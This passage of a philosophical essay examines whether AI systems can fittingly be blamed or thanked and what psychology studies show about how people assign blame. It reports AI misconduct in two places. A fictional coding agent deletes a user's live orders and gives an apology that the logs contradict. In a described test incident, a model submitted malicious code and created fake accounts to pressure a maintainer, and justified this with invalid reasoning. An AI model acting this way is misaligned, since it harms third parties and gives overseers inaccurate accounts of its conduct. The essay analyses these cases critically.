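- His daughter says that the system just decided, and that nobody can tell her how. This is blame from *ignorance*, and it suggests a failure to explain. The investigator would read the letter she received and find out whether anyone at the insurer could have told her more.
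- The case manager says she knew the decision was wrong, but the system wouldn't let her approve more days. This is blame from *diminished control*. The investigator would check whether the software allowed staff to override it, and what happened to those who did.
- A nurse says that no decent system would send home a man who can't stand up. This is *condemnation*, which suggests that the result crossed a moral line. The investigator would ask which results the insurer had ruled out in advance, whether it had tested for them, and who approved the program for use.

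All three people blame the program, but each complaint leads the investigator to something that people did or failed to do. The case manager's complaint would be especially useful if the insurer claimed that humans made all the decisions, because the insurer's records could show whether they were able to make them.

Killoran and Park don't test whether the type of complaint predicts the type of failure, and it may often fail to. A confused relative may have overlooked a clear explanation, and a case manager who could have stepped in has a motive to deny it. So a complaint is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a finding. The method also misses people who never complain. If very few patients appeal, an insurer can make many bad decisions and hear almost nothing about them.

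### Whether blaming a robot is wrong

In *Robots to Blame*, Babushkina (2020) objects much more strongly to blaming robots. Babushkina wants moral practices to remain rationally justifiable as social robots move into roles that only people used to fill. Babushkina claims that blaming robots fails to satisfy the rational constraints on blame and on related responses such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment, and that it is also morally wrong in itself.

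These claims need separate support, since an attitude can be irrational without being immoral, like fear of a harmless spider. The claim about rationality is close to the extended policy's premise that resentment fits only a target that can answer for what it does. Altehenger and Menges could accept much of the claim, because a reaction can be useful without being fitting.

The claim about morality is harder to defend. Blaming an innocent person is wrong largely because it hurts them, and Altehenger and Menges point out that this reason doesn't apply if blame can't hurt a machine. Blaming a machine would then have to wrong someone else, perhaps the victim, who gets an empty ritual when someone owes them an acknowledgement, or an innocent person who is blamed afterwards. These are good reasons not to blame a machine in many cases, but they depend on what else people do. Someone who curses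 a robot vacuum cleaner and then writes to its manufacturer doesn't seem to have wronged anybody.

Many people want AI systems to be blamed and even punished. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents and found similar results in a representative sample of 244 more. Each participant read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under human supervision or autonomously. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. They wanted to punish the machines even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.54, against 1.92 for humans).

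They tended to deny that punishing a machine would achieve retribution (−0.89 on a scale from −2 to 2) or deter it from future offences (−0.75), though they thought it could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay compensation.

Lima and colleagues suggest that the hope of reform may drive the wish to punish, but their data give this little support. Participants who expected more reform were no keener on punishment (a correlation of −0.02), while those who expected more deterrence or retribution were somewhat keener (0.34 and 0.28). So the contradiction between wanting to punish machines and doubting that it works may come partly from averaging people who think punishment would work and want it with people who want none. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Lima and colleagues report that most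 participants wished to punish the machines regardless.

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, review the small amount of research on whether blaming a machine is useful. They warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which courts might punish a developer, or even a machine, and still leave the victims unsatisfied. People can't make themselves feel better just because someone else was punished. Ungless and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program kept an unfair share of a fund. Participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the program's share, although they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

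Designers and courts have to deal with people's strong urge to blame machines. But the urge is weak evidence that blaming machines does any good, since the people who feel it mostly doubt that acting on it would serve the usual purposes of blame.

### Blame that builds responsibility

Parents often blame children for things the children only half understand to be wrong, partly to make them understand. In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer (2018) bases a general theory of responsibility on this kind of effect. On this theory, blame helps to build and maintain the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them, even though it seems to take that capacity for granted.

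Suppose Ana blames Ben for breaking a promise. She is calling on him to see a reason he missed, to regret missing it and to do better. If he responds with remorse, she can forgive him, and her forgiveness makes him more confident that he can act on such reasons in future. If he is instead indignant because he thinks he did nothing wrong, they have to argue it out, and at least one of them may learn something. McGeer thinks that people need exchanges like these throughout their lives, and that adults' moral capacities would weaken without them.

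To be responsible, someone needs only to be susceptible to the influence of blame and similar attitudes, "experienced as a form of moral address", rather than to have a finished capacity to respond to moral reasons. In McGeer's view, such blame is deserved as well as useful, and withholding it from people with this susceptibility would fail to respect them as persons.

Others resist the comparison with children. In *Consequentialism and the Responsibility of Children*, Brandenburg criticises theories that justify holding people to norms on the grounds that doing so cultivates their moral agency. She objects that these theories treat children as responsible in the same way as adults. Altehenger and Menges say that blaming children may sometimes be permissible because it has good effects, even if the children don't fully deserve it. On that view, even a machine that learned from blame would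 not necessarily deserve it.

Organisations are the other common comparison. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are "conversable" agents, ones that others can reason with. He has also applied the reasoning about children to nations. He thinks they are only embryonic agents, but that treating them as responsible may help to make them so. His argument about corporations builds largely on joint work with Christian List, who extends the approach to AI. According to Altehenger and Menges, List proposes backing an AI system's responsibility with assets or insurance, so that the system or its legal representatives could pay fines and compensation.

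Blame can change a corporation because its managers read the newspapers, feel embarrassed, worry about their jobs, and have the power to change its rules. An AI system has no members to do this on its behalf. Its developers could read the complaints and correct it, but then the blame is affecting the developers, so people might as well blame them directly. Insurance would compensate the victim without changing how the system behaves.

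Blame could work on the system itself only if something inside the system responded to it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay about future military robots, calls this "machine guilt". A robot with machine guilt could represent that it had done wrong within its area of work, and how serious the wrong was. These representations would cause it to change which actions it treats as acceptable, and it would not have to feel pain for this to happen.

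That is a good start, but the system would also have to tell justified criticism from unjustified. If an insurer's program correctly refuses a fraudulent claim, an angry response should not teach it to approve the next one. Ben's indignant reply to Ana matters for the same reason, because someone who gives in to all blame is responding to pressure and not to reasons. The revision would also have to last, which depends on how engineers design the system's memory and correction. A chatbot that apologises movingly but keeps no trace of the conversation when it starts the next one reproduces the visible part of McGeer's exchange, but does not get better at responding to reasons.

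Blame may be unnecessary even for a robot with machine guilt. The Gradient essay concedes that engineers could build a robot that revises its representations, without punishment, as soon as someone tells it that it has done wrong. Parents don't have that option with children. If a plain correction teaches a machine as much as an angry one, the comparison with children gives designers little reason to make a machine attract anger.

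Users might still prefer a machine that seemed sorry. According to the title of a 2014 study by Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, punishment satisfies people "if the transgressor responds to its communicative intent". If this holds for machines, a convincing show of remorse could close some of the gap that Ungless and colleagues worry about. The Gradient essay points out that robots would not need moral capacities for this, as long as people believed they had them. A company could therefore satisfy its customers' wish for retribution with such a show, and the customers might then lose interest in the people who could prevent the next failure. The extended policy is meant to discourage this kind of design.

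### Recording blame and inviting it

A company can record the blame people feel and learn from it without designing its system to attract more. For example, a hospital can investigate every complaint about a scanner, including the angry ones, without having the scanner say it is ashamed.

This distinction removes much of the conflict. Killoran and Park need people's complaints, and the protesters in Altehenger and Menges's examples need an audience, but none of them needs a machine that presents itself as guilty. Babushkina's rational constraints apply to the people doing the blaming, and a company can read their complaints without agreeing with them.

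Inviting blame can also make complaints less reliable as evidence of what went wrong. Suppose the insurer's program ended its letter to the daughter with "I made this decision, and I take full responsibility." She might now complain that the program is heartless, when otherwise she would have said that nobody could explain the decision. The insurer's failure is the same in both cases. Or she might not complain at all, since an effective attempt at repair can defuse the desire to punish, as Ungless and colleagues note, and anyone counting complaints would then miss the problem.

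The line between recording blame and inviting it is not always clear. The survey question "How much was the AI to blame?" suggests that an AI system can be at fault. It would be safer to ask what happened and what should have happened. Chatbots are more difficult because many people will complain to the chatbot itself. Ungless and colleagues suggest giving AI systems a structured way to handle ridicule and other social sanctions and use them as feedback, though they say researchers still need to find out whether people would accept this as an outlet. Such a system has to acknowledge the complaint, but it could do so by telling the user which team will review it (if that is true), without claiming to be at fault.

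The extended policy could still reduce complaints without reducing failures. People may be more likely to complain when they feel that someone has wronged them than when a dull form doesn't work, so toning down a system's accountability cues could lead them to complain less. A company might mistake that drop for an improvement or present it as one. A company that makes its system less inviting to blame should therefore make it easier to complain to a person, and should look for failures that nobody has reported.

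The distinction would matter less for a system that could learn from blame in the way McGeer describes. Inviting blame might then help the system improve, as it does with a child, and sending every complaint to a separate form would exclude the system from the exchange. But such a system would probably be able to answer for some of what it did, and the extended policy would allow designers to invite blame to that extent.

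## Working out what a system can be responsible for

A designer who wants a system to invite blame only for what it can be responsible for has to work out what that is. Suppose a bookseller uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. A small software company, the agent's *deployer*, provides it to her using a language model rented from a large AI developer. She asks the agent to tidy up the database behind her online shop and to leave alone anything that customers are using. The agent deletes two years of orders. When she asks what happened, it replies: "I made a terrible mistake. I saw that the table was live, but I panicked and deleted it anyway. I take full responsibility, and I will never do this again."

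A person who wrote that would invite blame, and perhaps forgiveness. Whether either reaction fits the agent depends partly on what "responsibility" means, and philosophers use the word in at least three senses.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, applies to AI three kinds of responsibility that the philosopher David Shoemaker distinguished in people. An act is *attributable* to you if it expresses your own attitudes, such as what you care about. You are *answerable* for it if others can ask you to justify it. You are *accountable* for it if others can hold you to demands and sanctions, and this is the kind of responsibility associated with resentment.

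Most of what adults do meets all three descriptions, but some actions meet one and not another. Suppose a mother keeps sending money to her grown son, though she agrees he has no claim on it and thinks she should stop. Her devotion is attributable to her, but she can't defend the payments as justified, because she doesn't believe they are. Tollon describes a normally considerate partner who snaps at you during a bad stretch at work. The outburst doesn't show what they stand for, yet you can still ask them to explain it and expect an apology. Psychopaths are Tollon's example of people who are not accountable. Their cruelty is attributable to them and they can give reasons for it, but they cannot appreciate why their victim's complaint matters, so resentment is not a fitting response to them, though contempt may be.

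"I take full responsibility" makes a claim in all three senses at once, and each sense needs different evidence.

### Whether a machine's conduct expresses anything about it

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some present or near-future AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. In their example, Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, finds a man lying in a narrow lane one night. Stopping would take time, his passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is watching, so he drives over the man. They then imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi that has learned to maximise profit and does the same thing for the same reason. If Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to the man's life, it is hard to see what would excuse Tesber.

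An obvious objection is that Tesber's "indifference" is only a figure of speech. The response uses Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory that an agent is blameworthy for an act if a desire for something bad, or the lack of a desire for something good, explains the act. The desire must be intrinsic, meaning that the agent wants the thing for itself and not as a means. The response therefore has to show that a machine can have such desires, and that lacking one can explain what it does.

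They consider four theories of desire. Three define a desire by what it does, whether that is disposing an agent to act, having the function of producing certain actions, or shaping learning through reward. Machines can have states like these. The fourth defines a desire as a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure, and they leave open whether a machine could have such a disposition.

Explaining an act by something missing is harder, because countless things are missing from any event. Crops may fail because the rains did not come, but nobody would say they failed because aliens did not bring eternal life to every creature. An absence explains an event only if the missing thing could easily have been there and would have made a difference. Tesber's engineers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, and then it would have stopped. A toddler could not easily have had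 such a sophisticated desire, so toddlers are not to blame under the theory.

If someone could easily have built Tesber differently, that is mainly a reason to blame the builder. Altehenger and colleagues can accept this, since their argument allows that the designers are blameworthy too. They also discuss an objection by the philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä, who compare robots to manipulated people because engineers install a robot's goals. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a man made ruthless by evil neuroscientists is still ruthless, even if punishing him would be unfair.

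The blame they defend is only a negative judgement of the agent and disapproval of what it did. It involves no resentment and doesn't justify punishment. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still think the coding agent's apology invites too much, because it invites forgiveness, which usually means giving up resentment.

Tollon rejects even the modest conclusion, holding that existing machines don't care about anything and that any values they stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. The disagreement is largely about what caring is. Tesber cares about profit if caring means having a goal that reliably guides action, but not if it requires the kind of commitment that makes up a person's character.

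Tesber has a single goal because its inventors stipulate one, but nobody can look up a real coding agent's goals. We first have to ask whether the agent was indifferent to the bookseller's orders or mistook the live table for an old copy. Deleting the wrong file by mistake doesn't show ill will, whether a person or a machine does it.

### Whether a machine can answer for what it did

Tigard (2021) argues in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* that people might be able to hold AI systems responsible. Gogoshin (2021) explains in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that Tigard relies on Shoemaker's division, so a machine with only one of the relevant features could be responsible in that respect alone. Tigard has also proposed "technological answerability", a system's capacity to recognise people's demands for answers and respond to them. Tollon's example is a streaming service that can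 tell a viewer why it recommended a show, perhaps because of the viewer's history or a sponsorship deal.

Tollon thinks such answers could be useful but doesn't count them as moral answerability. An explanation describes how an output came about, while a justification has to show that the output was right by standards from outside the system. Tollon held in 2022 that AI systems could offer only technical explanations.

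Language models have made that part of the argument out of date. The coding agent can say why a table looked redundant, defend the decision and concede a point when the bookseller finds a flaw. It's unclear whether these answers have much to do with why it deleted the table. A press officer can justify a minister's decision fluently without having had any part in it. Tollon also worries that companies could use satisfying answers to gloss over ethical problems in a design. So a reviewer shouldn't treat fluent answers as evidence of answerability until someone has compared them with what the system does.

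### Whether resentment needs a target that can feel

Tollon holds that an agent can be accountable only if it can weigh other people's interests and understand a complaint from the injured person's side. Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, build on Strawson to set a stricter requirement. A responsible agent must be able to feel reactive attitudes such as resentment, recognise such attitudes in others as demands for better treatment, and respond to those demands. They conclude that "weak AI", which copies human behaviour without any will or inner life, is never responsible, but that "strong AI", which has an inner life, could be if it had the right emotions.

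Weak AI wouldn't become an appropriate target of blame just by becoming so common that it took part in most moral decisions. Similarly, if 55% of the world's population were three or younger, it still wouldn't be appropriate to blame a three-year-old for murder.

Much of their conclusion follows from how they define weak AI. A reviewer needs to know whether the coding agent is weak AI, and on this they can only recommend healthy scepticism, adding that people can't look inside their neighbours either. Gogoshin argues instead that because people can't observe one another's reasons, blame and praise mostly track and train behaviour, so a robot that reliably followed its community's moral rules would meet the standard people actually apply. But people do care about reasons when they learn them. If you find out that a friend kept every promise only to get at your money, you will think differently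 of him.

The deepest disagreement is about whether moral agency requires consciousness. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an entity could be a moral agent without having any experiences. Semler considers four capacities that moral agency requires: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding why things are right or wrong. None of them seems to require feeling. For example, you can learn from a description that someone is in pain, and count that as a reason to help, without feeling anything yourself.

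Semler then imagines a philosophical zombie, a being that works exactly as a human does but feels nothing. The zombie harms someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler doubts that its inability to feel what the victim feels is enough to stop us from holding it responsible.

In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, a reply to a similar argument by Neil Levy, Madva (2019) holds that the missing feelings do matter. On Madva's Strawsonian view, responsible agents must be able to feel the sting of blame, and to feel resentment and gratitude themselves. A zombie can shout that it will never forgive you, but it isn't angry. Madva finds it absurd to praise something wholeheartedly while knowing for certain that it can't feel anything in response, and Madva can't see how it could deserve the praise.

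Semler concedes that praise meant to make its target happy would be out of place with an unconscious agent, but it is hard to see what would settle the rest of the disagreement. Madva suspects that both sides end up appealing to intuitions, and Semler claims at least to have shifted the burden of proof. A designer can often leave open whether moral agency requires consciousness, because a system that doesn't respond to moral reasons isn't a moral agent on either view. Semler doesn't think simple chatbots are moral agents either. The question matters only for a system that meets every other condition for moral agency.

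### When gratitude fits

Gratitude requires goodwill, as Strawson held, but how much the giver sacrifices also matters. A neighbour who gives up a night's sleep to drive you to hospital deserves more thanks than one who looks up a taxi firm's number. The second neighbour still deserves some, so sacrifice seems to affect how much gratitude is appropriate more than whether any is. Sacrifice is also evidence of goodwill, since people rarely give up a night's sleep for someone they don't care about.

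On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, indifference can be enough for blame but never for gratitude. The man in the lane has no reason to be grateful to Tesber if it stops for him only because an accident would cost money. A machine without concern for anyone could therefore deserve disapproval for the harm it does but no thanks for the good. Altehenger and colleagues think a machine could show goodwill, though, and give the example of a healthcare robot that acts on an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering.

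Resentment also involves a demand that someone has failed to meet, whereas people are usually most grateful for things they couldn't have demanded. The bookseller is entitled to have the agent leave her orders alone, so she doesn't owe it thanks for every day it does. In another way, gratitude requires less of the person it's directed at. If a two-year-old gives her crying father half her biscuit, it seems right for him to be grateful, though it would be ridiculous to resent her for keeping it.

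Sacrifice is the hardest condition for a machine to meet. A coding agent that spends all night recovering files doesn't need sleep, and a company pays for the electricity. If the agent has no welfare, it is hard to see what it could sacrifice, so consciousness may matter even more for gratitude than for blame. If desires are enough to give a system interests, it arguably gives something up when it sets one goal aside for another, but it would presumably be owed little thanks for that.

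Smith and Vickers say people can be pleased with what weak AI does for them, as long as they don't treat that pleasure as appreciation of its goodwill. If the agent recovers the bookseller's orders, she can be relieved and delighted, but her gratitude would be better directed at the engineer who insisted on keeping backups.

### A profile of the coding agent

A reviewer can't settle these debates before a product launch, but can record what is known about the relevant capacities. The five-line profile below describes a fictional agent, with invented entries.

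| Capacity | What the reviewer asks | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to moral reasons | Does it act differently when a morally relevant fact changes? | Weak. In tests, a warning that real customers would lose their orders barely reduced deletions. |
| Accurate account of its own conduct | Do its explanations match the logs? | Poor. It said it saw that the table was live, but the log shows no check. |
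| Lasting change after criticism | Does a correction still work next week, and for other customers? | Limited. It keeps notes for each project, but the underlying model stays the same. |
| Ability to make amends | What can it repair or pay for? | Partial. It can restore a backup if there is one, but has no money and can't authorise a refund. |
| One continuing agent | Is the thing that receives the blame the thing that acted? | Doubtful. Many copies run at once, and the developer regularly replaces the model. |

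The best evidence on moral reasons comes from an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

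AISI later replayed the scenario. When researchers asked the model about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. But telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often.

On Semler's account, an agent that responds to moral reasons has to notice a morally relevant fact, treat it as a reason, and be able to change its decision because of it. Mythos 5 seems to have managed the first step, at least when asked, but failed at the last. This result supports blame in the attributability sense, because a lack of concern for the maintainer would explain the attack. Anthropic made roughly this kind of criticism when it called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But the result counts against blame in the accountability sense, since there is little point in making a moral demand of a system that doesn't change its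 decisions in response to moral facts.

The model may also have disbelieved what the researchers told it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report on the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that it frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. A false belief can excuse a person, but it is a poor excuse if they had no good grounds for it, as when a driver hears a thud and tells himself it was a pothole. Claude had a much better excuse in four other incidents that Anthropic has described, because it had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

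The deployer could run a similar experiment on the coding agent by varying only whether the table holds real orders and counting the deletions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also provide evidence on how accurately models describe themselves. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. These results show that what a model says about harm can be a poor guide to what it will do. They don't show how often models misreport their reasons, because models, like people, can act on bad reasons and report them accurately.

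Records are therefore safer evidence than a system's own testimony. When Anthropic checked for further incidents like the four, it scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no others as severe. An inaccurate confession can make a system look guiltier than it is. In the bookseller's case, the agent's apology describes defiance, claiming that it saw the table was live and deleted it anyway, but the log suggests carelessness. The log also can't confirm that the agent panicked.

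The evidence on lasting change is thinner. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less in the replayed scenario, but their outputs also described it as a test more often, which may explain some of the improvement. Even if all of the improvement was real, it came from building new models, and Mythos 5 did not learn from the criticism. AISI changed in a more familiar way, by no longer leaving internet access on by default in its cyber tests and by improving its security and monitoring. The coding agent's notes are a modest version of such a change, but they don't help the next customer. If engineers gave the agent a longer memory, the reviewer would have to update the entry.

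Making amends has a practical part and a moral part. If the coding agent restores the orders, the bookseller has them back, whatever kind of mind the agent has. Semler's zombie also offers compensation, but the coding agent has nothing to pay with. Whether the agent could sincerely acknowledge a wrong depends on how the disputes about caring and consciousness are resolved, so the reviewer should record only what the agent can repair.

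The 43 runs also show why it matters what counts as one agent. If each run was a separate agent, nine of them misbehaved and 34 did not, and the nine were finished before anyone could complain to them. If the model is the agent, it has a tendency to misbehave in about a fifth of runs of this kind, and people can criticise that tendency much as they criticise someone's temper. Asking the model for an explanation is harder than disapproving of it, because a new run has no record of what an earlier one did unless someone supplies it. When the coding agent writes "I will never do this again", the "I" might be the session that is about to end, the model, or the product, and only the company can keep the promise.

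### What to show users when experts disagree

Schwitzgebel and Sebo advise conveying experts' uncertainty rather than a confident middling status, so a reviewer shouldn't add up the lines of the profile. An agent that does well on two of the five lines is not two-fifths responsible. If it told the bookseller "I am partly to blame", it would be claiming a definite share of responsibility, which none of the evidence supports.

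Reviewers also have to separate philosophical disagreements from factual questions that nobody has checked. Philosophers disagree about whether unconscious machines can be responsible, but the coding agent's engineers can find out in an afternoon whether it will remember a correction next week. If the company knows that the agent keeps nothing outside the project's notes, it would be misleading for the agent to say that experts disagree about whether it can learn from its mistakes.

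The theories also disagree less about this agent than their range suggests, since none of them gives it good grounds to say "I take full responsibility." Altehenger and colleagues defend disapproval without resentment. Tollon would exempt the agent altogether, as would Smith and Vickers. Gogoshin would want it to follow moral rules reliably, and Semler would want it to respond to moral reasons. On Tigard's approach, it could be responsible in one respect but not the others.

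The main remaining doubt is whether the deletion expressed an attitude of the agent's own. The agent doesn't need to raise this with someone who has just lost two years of orders. But if she asks whether it even cared, it could tell her that experts disagree about whether a system like it can care about anything, and that, according to the log, it deleted the table without checking it first.

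## Which features draw blame, and where the blame ends up

The bookseller won't consult a profile of the coding agent before she gets angry. Psychologists have studied how people assign blame in cases like hers, and that blame may not match what a system can answer for. Most of their experiments use short written stories and measure judgements of fault more than anger.

### An AI system that chooses how to reach a goal

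*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, 2026) reports five such experiments. In most of the stories, a man called Henry Brown uses an AI assistant, which hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so participants could blame the AI more without blaming Brown less.

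In the main experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions.

- Brown orders the AI to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at the bank, so he chooses both the goal and the means. On average, participants rated Brown's blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4.
- Brown only asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides that hacking is the best way to do it. Participants rated Brown's blame at 49.7 and the AI's at 73.7.
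- Brown mentions that he wants money for a political campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence, so it chooses the goal as well as the means. The ratings were 49.4 for Brown and 73.2 for the AI.

The AI hacked the same bank each time, but participants blamed it about 26 points more when the hacking was its own idea. Letting it choose the goal too did not significantly increase the blame. This is surprising because a system that seeks power on its own initiative sounds more alarming than one that takes a careless request too far, and the scale had room for higher ratings. Perhaps participants had already concluded that the AI had chosen to commit a crime, and its reason made little difference to them.

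Brown's ratings are also odd, because participants blamed him as much in the last version, where he asks for nothing, as when he asked for money. Some people may pick a number near the middle when they aren't sure, so a rating of 50 doesn't necessarily mean "half to blame". The differences between versions are more informative than the ratings themselves.

Carro and Lagnado attribute the pattern to autonomy. People seem to regard an AI that follows explicit orders as a tool under the user's control, and one that chooses its own method as acting on its own. Participants' explanations give this some support. In a preliminary experiment, 50 people read a story in which the AI chose to hack. About 20% of their explanations mentioned autonomy, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, and 18% mentioned breaking a norm.

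The study's design can't isolate the cause of the 26-point difference, because more than one thing changes between versions of the story. When Brown doesn't order a crime, the AI is the only party that intends one. The versions in which the AI chooses also describe it in much more human terms. When Brown asks only for money, the story adds that the AI "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack. The story could instead say that the program searched for ways to make money and ran the one it ranked highest, but nobody knows how much of the difference would remain with that wording.

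The bookseller's situation is closest to the one in which Brown asks only for money, because the bookseller set a goal and the coding agent chose to delete a table. These results suggest people would blame the agent heavily even if it had never apologised.

### The same act by a person and by a machine

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. Another 160 people read either that the AI told Brown to hack the bank, or that it told him only to make money and the hacking was his own idea. Comparing their ratings with the earlier ones shows how much people blame a human and an AI for the same behaviour.

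| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 86.7 | 57.3 |
| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| Told the other only to make money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chose to hack the bank in order to make money | 93.9 | 73.7 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every case, by about 40 points for obeying an order but only 20 for choosing to hack. This fits the autonomy explanation. A person can refuse a criminal order, so people blame him for obeying almost as much as if the crime had been his own idea. They seem to doubt that an AI can refuse, although developers train many assistants to do so.

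Other experiments have found no such gap. Meier and colleagues gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. People blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that party was human. Neither party in these stories was obeying the other. That may explain part of the disagreement with Carro and Lagnado, but it doesn't explain the 20-point gap for a freely chosen crime.

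Findings on self-driving cars also conflict. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Awad and colleagues in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both made mistakes. They also cite one by Franklin and colleagues that found more blame for automated drivers. So people don't consistently blame machines more or less than they blame each other, and the amount of blame depends on what the machine did and who else was involved.

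### Adding the developer to the story

A company that builds or deploys an AI system may hope that customers will blame the system rather than the company. Carro and Lagnado tested a similar situation by adding a negligent developer to the story.

In the scenario where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants rated Brown's blame at 87.5, the developer's at 77.8 and the AI's at 49.2. In the scenario where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not tested its security adequately, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked. Participants blamed the developer most (82.2), then the AI (68.5) and Brown (36.4).

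People blamed Brown 13 points less when the story included the developer, even though his shopping trip gave them a new reason to blame him. Their blame of the AI did not change significantly. People can therefore blame an AI system heavily and still blame the company behind it more.

But these participants knew exactly what the developer had done wrong, and customers usually don't. The bookseller has read the agent's apology, but unless someone tells her, she doesn't know how the software company tested the agent or whether it considered requiring her approval before deletions.

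In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado left out the developer and split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out. When hacking was the AI's own idea, participants rated the tool's blame at 79.3 and the language model's at 69.9. The average, about 75, is almost the same as for the undivided AI, but blame for Brown, the human, fell from 49.7 to 28.2. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across the parts, which leaves less for the human, even though participants weren't asked to divide a fixed amount.

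Many real agents have this structure, including the coding agent, whose language model belongs to another company. After the deletion, the deployer could accurately report that the model misjudged the table and the database tool then removed it. The experiment suggests that such an explanation might draw attention away from people. But it only shows this for a user, and someone would have to test whether the effect also benefits a company.

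### Giving an AI system a name and hobbies

The experiments so far changed what the AI did, but *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) changed how human it seemed. Joo collected the data in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so participants had much less experience talking to AI systems than people do now.

In one experiment, 163 participants read about an AI system that put high-status people first for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Some read only that it was an artificial intelligence. Others read that its name was Tay and that he was a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and coffee, had a dog, and loved *Star Wars*. On a scale from 1 to 7, average blame for the AI was 2.36 without the description and 3.03 with it. The description did not reduce blame for the programmers, the company or the government; that blame rose slightly, but not significantly.

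In a second experiment, with 101 participants, the AI in the story showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Half of the participants were told the AI was "Tony", a fun-loving guitarist who was aware of his situation and could make intentional decisions. This time participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility between the AI, the team managing it, its programmer, the company and the government. With the description, the AI's average share was 10.2% rather than 5.8%, and the company's was 23.2% rather than 29.5%. None of the other shares changed significantly.

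Joo interprets the drop in the company's share of the blame as an early sign of scapegoating, but the evidence is thin. Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and neither result would have been significant on the stricter two-tailed test. The shares also had to add up to a fixed total, so a 4.4-point rise in the AI's share would lower the others by a combined 4.4 points even if nobody thought better of the company. When people could rate each party separately, the company got no benefit.

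Still, the company lost the points of blame and the programmer did not. Joo suggests that people can easily excuse a company because its role is vague, whereas a programmer clearly influenced what the AI does.

Giving a machine a body and a greeting may draw less blame to it than giving it a biography. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, had 48 people in Japan play a bargaining game against a woman, a small robot and a computer. The researchers falsely told participants that past players had won 500 yen on average, and arranged the game so that everyone would win less. The robot nodded and said it would do its best, while the computer did neither. Participants held the robot and the computer about equally responsible for their poor winnings, rating them 3.02 and 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 7.

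Players who thought the robot could feel tended to hold it more responsible relative to themselves (a correlation of 0.34), while those who thought it was good at planning and thinking tended to hold it less responsible (−0.43). Neither correlation was significant for the computer.

Kawai and colleagues suggest that the result for planning seems to conflict with the finding that autonomy attracts blame because people in the two cases differed in how much they knew about what went wrong. The hacking stories make clear who did what. In the game, players couldn't tell whether their own choices or the robot's had cost them money, and they may have assumed that a clever robot wouldn't make mistakes. Similarly, before the bookseller finds out what happened, she might wonder whether her instructions were unclear, especially if the agent seems very capable.

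A robot's apparent gender can also affect how people react to it. *Who is responsible?* reports a study in which adolescents liked a female robot less when it expressed negative emotions but liked a male robot more when it did the same. In another study, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands but did not like female robots that refused them. Both studies measured liking, and people can dislike a robot without blaming it.

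### Why studies of humanlike systems disagree

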